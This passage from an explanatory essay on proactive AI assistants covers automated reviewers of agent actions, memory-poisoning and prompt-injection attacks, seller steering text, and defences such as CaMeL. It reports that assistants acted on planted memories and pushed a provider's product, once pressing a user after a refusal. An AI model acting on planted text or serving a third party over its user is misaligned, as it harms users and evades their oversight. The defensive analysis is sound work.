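| 9,280 of 10,000 actions not reviewed | How much work stayed within existing limits | Whether the user wanted those actions |
| 713 of 720 requests approved | How seldom the reviewer held up the work | Whether the approvals were correct |
| About 200 times fewer stops for a person | How much less often people had to respond | Whether people would have caught something the reviewer missed |
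| 90.3% of synthetic overreach cases refused | How well the reviewer recognised invented cases of unintended data transfer, weakened security and irreversible operations | How common overreach is in real work, or how often the reviewer misses it there |

The reduction in stops is not evidence of safety by itself, since Full Access would reduce them to zero. It is impressive only in combination with the 90.3%. OpenAI also reports that 99.93% of all actions went ahead, but most of these never reached the reviewer. Codex can still overreach inside the sandbox, for instance by rewriting half of a project when the user wanted one bug fixed.

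Trębacz and colleagues compared Auto-review's decisions with people's on a sample of requests from March 2026 that users had approved. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. It therefore seldom blocks work that people have approved, but this isn't evidence that the work was safe, because some of those users were probably approving requests without much thought, which is the problem Auto-review was meant to solve.

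Combining these figures gives only a rough estimate of how many bad requests the reviewer missed. If all seven refusals were correct and the reviewer catches 90.3% of real overreach, the 720 requests would have contained about 7.8 bad ones, and it would have missed fewer than one. But some of the refusals may have been false alarms, and real overreach may be harder to recognise than invented examples. OpenAI acknowledges that a reviewer of this sort can make mistakes and does not guarantee security.

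Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar setting called auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. In the version Anthropic introduced in March 2026, Claude could read files and edit the project without review, much as Codex can inside its sandbox. The reviewing model received the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations of them, so it had to judge independently whether an action fitted the request.

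Personal assistants would be harder to review than coding agents. A programmer's work mostly takes place in one folder, so a sandbox can hold over 90% of it. Most of what Duet does for the café owner (refunds, a permit, an email to an investor) eventually affects other people, so a reviewer would have to examine a much larger share of it. Programmers also usually begin with a written request that a reviewer can compare with the action, but a proactive assistant may have no such request.

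### Predicting what a person would allow

A reviewer could also learn from a particular person's earlier decisions. In a paper at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Wu and colleagues used the answers from their study to train a system that predicts whether someone would agree to share a piece of data. A language model uses examples of the person's own decisions to predict new ones, including decisions about types of data it hasn't seen before. The system combines this with collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations, which adds the decisions of people who have answered similarly.

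The researchers had reason to expect this to work, because many people made consistent choices within one area of life. About 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment and in smart-home tasks, compared with only 32% to 44% in shopping, finance and travel. People's choices are therefore hardest to predict in some of the areas where a wrong disclosure could do the most harm.

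The system's predictions matched people's decisions 85.1% of the time. Without any of the person's history, accuracy was 66.9%, and adding decisions from one to four earlier tasks improved it by 10.8%. Wu and colleagues also report a precision of 92.8% (the share of positive predictions that were correct) and a recall of 85.2% (the share of actual positive decisions that the system predicted). If "positive" means a decision to share, these figures imply that people chose to share in about 70% of the test cases. A program that always shared would then have been right about 70% of the time, which makes the overall accuracy less impressive, and the version without history would have been no better than that program.

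The same calculation suggests that the full system would have shared data in about 15% of the cases where the person had refused. These errors made up fewer than 5% of all decisions, so they barely affect the accuracy. But an unwanted disclosure affects the person very differently from a needless question.

One remedy is for the system to decide only when it is confident. With a stricter threshold, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left some cases undecided. The paper's introduction describes this as a "compromise on making predictions for 74.1% of the data", which could mean that the system decides 74.1% of cases or leaves 74.1% undecided. Either way, at least a quarter of the decisions would still need another method, such as asking the person. This is still a sensible way to use predictions, because it saves the person's attention for the doubtful cases.

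Even with perfect accuracy, the system would only predict what people allow, and they often allow too much. By the researchers' standard of what each task required, no participant gave appropriate permission for every piece of data, and fewer than one in five did so for at least 90% of the data types. Participants often withheld sensitive details that a task needed, such as social security numbers, and shared harmless-sounding ones that it didn't. A system that copied these decisions would repeat the errors without the person noticing. If it also stored its predictions as the person's decisions, its confidence would rise without good reason.

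### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

A second opinion is most useful when it relies on different evidence. Suppose Ana's assistant concludes that she wants to leave the call and acts on that conclusion, which has a 29% chance of being wrong. A reviewer that caught 90% of such errors, whatever their cause, would cut the chance of a wrong action to about 3%. But suppose half of the errors arise because the assistant's search missed an important email, and the reviewer sees only what that search found. The reviewer would catch none of those errors and 90% of the rest, so the chance of a wrong action would be about 16%. These figures are invented, but any gap in the evidence that the assistant and reviewer share weakens the check.

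The reviewer has the same difficulty as the assistant, because it must also infer what Ana wants to decide whether an action fits. Given three missed calls and no hospital email, a careful reviewer would also conclude that she probably wants to leave. The tests of Auto-review don't cover this kind of error well. Their invented cases involve actions that go beyond what the user intended, so a reviewer that knows the intention can catch them. Ana's assistant would instead propose an action that fits its mistaken idea of her intention.

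Designers can make the two judgments less alike. The reviewer could search Ana's mail itself, with different queries, and might find the hospital email. It could also work only from what she has said and done, without seeing the assistant's conclusion. Using a different model may help too, though two models trained on similar text will probably share many assumptions about why people miss meetings.

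A reviewer can also avoid much of the problem by relying on checks that depend less on her goal, for example how bad the action would be if the assistant had misunderstood her. Declining the whole series would harm her if she wanted to stay, she never asked for it, and she might not be able to reverse it alone. A reviewer could therefore send that action to her for approval even if it also inferred that she probably wanted to leave. It could also hold the draft message that mentions the hospital, because she could not take the message back once it was sent. The reviewer would not have to determine whether she would mind, and she could delete the sentence about the hospital before the rest went out.

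## When other people's text is mistaken for the user's wishes

Other people wrote most of the text in Ana's inbox, and much of it asks for something. Ana can usually tell their wishes from her own, but her assistant reads her mail, her calendar and its own notes about her as one long stretch of text, and has to work out which parts show what she wants. Suppose the organiser of the Monday call wants a smaller group and writes that Ana seems to have moved on and can come off the invitation. If the assistant takes this as evidence of Ana's goal, it may decline the series, serving the organiser's wish instead of hers. The assistant could make the same mistake by misreading Ana's behaviour, but when it relies on text from other people, they can cause the mistake on purpose.

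### The confused deputy

In computer security, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of the wrong person is called a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company also kept its billing records in that directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the records.

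The code that wrote the output had been correct until the company gave the compiler its extra permission. In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters", and it could not specify whose authority to use for each file. Hardy's solution was a capability, which both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. To get debugging output, a user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not give it one for the billing records without already having one.

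Someone who emails Ana can't change her calendar, but her assistant can, so it may become a confused deputy if it acts on what the email says. Capabilities alone would not solve this, because the assistant is allowed to decline her meetings and it is hard to tell whether a particular attempt to do so comes from her or the organiser.

### When no prompt starts the work

Many defences against prompt injection compare an assistant's proposed action with the user's request. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), for example, gives a reviewing model the user's original prompt, the proposed action and the source of each input, and has it check whether the action serves the user's stated goal. If Ana has asked for a summary of her mail and the assistant tries to forward her inbox to a stranger, the mismatch is obvious. But if a proactive assistant has only a goal it inferred from planted text, an action that follows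 that text will match the goal.

Planted text can also affect an assistant's later sessions. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in which an outside document causes an assistant to store a false memory about its user. The attack succeeds only if the assistant stores the memory, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the planted memories, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 that aimed to change an agent's actions. Once an assistant had retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker intended in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model.

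*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) studied personal agents that process mail in the background. An attack succeeded if a single email planted a memory, left no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user, and changed the agent's later behaviour. Attacks succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on Anthropic's agent toolkit with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's resistance in the other experiment therefore seems to depend on the attack and the surrounding software as well as on the model.

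Companies already try a mild version of this. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, written to make AI assistants remember a company favourably. Many of the prompts were behind buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. All 31 companies were real businesses, including a security vendor. Microsoft did not measure how many of the attempts changed an assistant's memory.

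A false memory can badly distort an inference. Suppose a planted note says that Ana likes to drop regular calls, and her assistant believes she said so. It might judge that she would be ten times as likely to say this if she wanted to leave the calls as if she were temporarily unable to attend. After three missed calls, the note raises its estimate that she wants to leave from 0.71 to 0.96, which is above the 0.92 at which declining the series looks better than doing nothing. If the assistant has already found the hospital email, which lowers the estimate to 0.20, the note raises it back to 0.71. But an outsider could plant the note whatever Ana wanted, so an assistant that knew where it came from should hardly change its estimate.

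*MemHarmBench* (2026) usefully distinguishes supplying information from setting rules for future behaviour. The organiser is entitled to tell Ana's assistant that the call has moved to ten o'clock, but not that Ana wants it to decline calls from now on.

### How a seller can influence a proactive assistant

An outsider may not need to plant a memory or obtain private data to steer an assistant. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether the provider of a product or service could steer a proactive assistant using only the text attached to that product or service. The provider could not see the user's data, change the facts about any product or give the assistant new permissions.

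In the steering text, the provider directed the assistant to keep the provider's product at the centre of the recommendation, connect it with what the assistant knew about the user, and offer help with a next step, such as preparing a setup checklist. The provider wrote the same general directions for everyone, and the assistant added personal reasons for choosing the product.

In each test, a simulated user had four firm requirements, some preferences and a choice of three products that all met the requirements. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six different models played the user. The researchers ran 144 tests for each combination of user model, text and environment. The environments were PARE, a set of simulated apps in which the assistant can read the user's notes; TGL, which first decides whether to offer help; and ProPerSim, which retrieves memories of the user. The main measure was how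 often the user explicitly chose the provider's product.

| Environment | Neutral text | Steering text | Steering text, when the product was worse than its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 50.0–89.6% |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 12.5–58.3% |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 16.7–29.2% |

The first two columns of figures are averages over the six user models, and the last is the range across them. With neutral text, no simulated user chose the provider's product when it was the worse option. Five other assistant models, tested with GPT-5 as the user, were also susceptible in every environment.

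The 77-point gain in PARE probably overstates the danger. With neutral text, PARE's assistant almost never related the product to the user's circumstances, so the steering text also made perfunctory recommendations more persuasive. In ProPerSim, the assistant already personalised its recommendations, so the gain of about 34 points may better indicate the danger in a well-designed assistant.

Personal reasons were the most effective part. With GPT-5 as both assistant and user in PARE, the product was chosen 43.8% of the time when it was kept at the centre. Adding personal reasons raised this to 79.9%, while adding offers of help without personal reasons lowered it to 34.0%. The researchers also showed simulated users 43 of the proposals again in different versions. Lengthening the impersonal versions to about 970 words raised acceptance only from 55.8% to 60.5%, while versions of about 340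 words that correctly matched the product to the user were accepted 90.7% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also ran 25 longer conversations in which a provider wanted something the user had reasons to refuse. In one, a software company wanted to publish a private thank-you message as a testimonial. The user declined, and the assistant asked whether they would reconsider if the company used only their first name. It accepted the user's second refusal. Across the 25 tasks, full approval rose from two cases to six, and the assistant supported the provider's goal at least once in 92% of conversations, up from 32%.

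Neither action permissions nor approval requests address this well. The assistant stayed within its permissions, and the user made the final decision. Even if an approval request stated the goal and gave only true reasons, the user wouldn't know that the seller had chosen the conclusion. However, the experiment used invented tasks and simulated users, so its percentages don't predict what real people would buy. It also assumed that the steering text would reach the assistant, and did not test whether existing defences would stop it.

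### Labels, isolation and tracking

Filters that scan for hostile instructions are easy to add, but they miss ones that look like ordinary text. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested filters on pairs of business emails written to differ in one clause. In one version, that clause claimed authority the user had not given. Two of Meta's filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stronger defences therefore enforce rules outside the model.

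One such defence is to label each piece of context with its author. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes FIDES, which labels content by how far the system trusts it and how confidential it is, then checks the labels against a policy at every tool call. An assistant could use author labels to give the organiser's remark less weight than something Ana wrote. But an author label may not show whom the text is about. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes attacks in which a post truthfully states one person's preference and another person's assistant stores it as its own user's. Checking the author label or the truth of the post misses this error, because both the label and the post are correct.

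Designers can also keep untrusted text from determining which actions the assistant takes, and track private data so that it reaches only permitted recipients. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does both.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL builds on Willison's proposal to divide an assistant between two language models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the mail or documents. The privileged model writes a short program that sets out the steps. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, but cannot use any tools.

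Suppose Ana asks her assistant to send the project budget to Ben, a colleague whose address is in a shared document. The privileged model writes a program that opens the budget, has the quarantined model find Ben's address, and sends the file there. If someone has planted an instruction in the document to forward Ana's inbox, the privileged model never reads it, so the instruction cannot add that step to the program. This guarantee, called control-flow integrity, holds however persuasive the planted text is.

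The planted text could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore labels every value, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these labels as recording where the value came from and who may read it. Before the file goes out, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. If only Ana's team may read the budget and the address belongs to someone outside the team, the software refuses to send the file.

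This second protection works only as well as the policy, and the text can still be false. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) also identifies "branch steering", in which false information leads the program down a harmful path that it already contains. For example, a program that closes cookie notices might click on an advertisement made to look like one.

### What the protection costs

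In early tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks with a fairly small drop in completed tasks. Some later results are much less favourable. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own design. *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of ordinary tasks. Both papers promote rival systems, so their comparisons are not disinterested.

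The difference depends partly on whether the data policies are on. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), turning them on reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed to 18 of 48 with both models tested, because many legitimate tasks need to send data where a strict policy forbids it. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, left the policies off. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL then lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better models seem to write programs that handle more surprises, so the loss with policies off may keep shrinking.

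CaMeL's measured benefit is shrinking as well. On Peters-Gill and colleagues' security benchmark, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against an unprotected GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. But the benchmark contains a fixed set of attacks, and the researchers point out that larger tests have found successful attacks on every frontier model they covered. These results don't make CaMeL unnecessary, because its guarantee also applies to attacks nobody has thought of yet.

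Peters-Gill and colleagues' main finding is that the guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. In their example, one agent fetched job applications from a database, a coordinating agent had them summarised, and a third agent sent the summary to a colleague. Each agent used CaMeL, but the coordinator put the summary into its instructions to the third agent, which trusted them as if they came from a user. Text planted in the database could therefore make the third agent send the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They stopped it by passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels, which reduced the rate of successful attacks from 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL to zero.

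### When the goal comes from untrusted text

A proactive assistant could pass off other people's text as the user's request in the same way, without any other agents. Suppose one part of Ana's assistant reads her mail, concludes that she wants to leave the Monday call, and passes this to CaMeL as her request. CaMeL would write a safe program for leaving the call and prevent any later email from changing it, but the assistant would already have taken the goal from the organiser's remark.

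As with Conseca, hiding the mail from the component that infers the goal would restore the guarantee but also hide the hospital visits. Foerster and colleagues add that CaMeL's design can't handle even an explicit request if the steps for carrying it out are in an untrusted document. Progent changes its policy during tasks of this kind.

Mail could instead trigger only a short list of harmless goals. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a scheduling agent that, after each email from the other person, can only reply, or end the exchange and add the meeting. The organiser's message could lead Ana's assistant to draft a reply or ask her a question, but never to decline the series. Planted text could still determine which permitted goal the assistant pursues, so the worst outcome would depend on the most harmful goal on the list. The restriction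 would also rule out help that nobody listed in advance, which is much of what makes a proactive assistant attractive.

Ana could also confirm the goal, which would make it a trusted request under CaMeL. The assistant's question should name the source of the evidence. "The organiser says you want to leave this call. Do you?" is much easier to answer correctly than a question that presents the same conclusion as the assistant's own. Confirmation works well when Ana already knows whether she wants something, but less well for a purchase, where the provider study suggests that people may approve a choice someone else has steered.

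Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. They give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. If the claim is true, a good assistant should take it into account, and a system that ignores all outside text would wrongly disregard it. If the claim is false, the same sentence is an attack. The argument is informal and assumes that the assistant cannot check the claim when it decides. The assistant could often ask the department head, just as Ana's assistant could ask Ana, though this would mean another interruption.

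### People who never agreed

Even an assistant that correctly identifies who wrote each message may wrong the people it reads about. Suppose Ben emails Ana in confidence that he is looking for another job. Ana's manager then asks her for next year's staffing plan, and her assistant drafts an email saying that Ben may leave. The draft serves Ana's goal, and she connected her mailbox to the assistant, but Ben never agreed to let an assistant read his message and probably doesn't know that Ana has one.

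The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain Ben's complaint. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argues that people should gather and share information in ways that fit the setting and follow its norms. A patient, for example, expects a doctor to tell a specialist about a symptom, but not to tell an employer. The theory describes each flow of information by five features, and *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) stresses that changing even one creates a new flow that needs its own justification.

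| Feature | Ben's message | The assistant's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ben | Ana, through her assistant |
| Recipient | Ana | Ana's manager |
| Subject | Ben | Ben |
| Type of information | His search for a job | His search for a job |
| Condition of sharing | In confidence | None that Ben accepted |

The information is the same, but the sender, recipient and condition have all changed. Ana's consent to connect her mailbox does not settle whether this is acceptable. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) criticises relying on consent even when people are asked, because they cannot understand every relevant fact when they agree. Ben was never asked, so only the norms of the setting protect him.

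Models don't apply those norms reliably. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) simulated conversations in which one model held private information and another sought it. The models shared it with people who were entitled to it and needed it, but also with people who were not entitled. CaMeL's list of permitted readers could enforce part of a norm from outside the model by allowing only Ana to read Ben's message. But someone would still have to choose the permitted readers for every message in Ana's inbox, and Ben's wishes may be clear only from his wording.

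The theory is weaker on what an assistant infers. Even if Ben had said nothing, the assistant might have guessed from his declined meetings and a new CV in a shared folder that he was leaving. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) notes that contextual integrity covers information with an obvious meaning, such as someone's age, but not what software can infer from other data. It also objects that a theory based on norms tends to favour established practice. If assistants routinely read everyone's mail, people may come to expect it, and Ben's complaint would be somewhat weaker. Nissenbaum's later work partly answers this objection by also judging norms by their effects on the people involved and by the purposes of the setting. By that test, Ana's assistant should leave Ben's plans out of the email even if reading everyone's mail becomes common, because colleagues need to be able to confide in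 one another.
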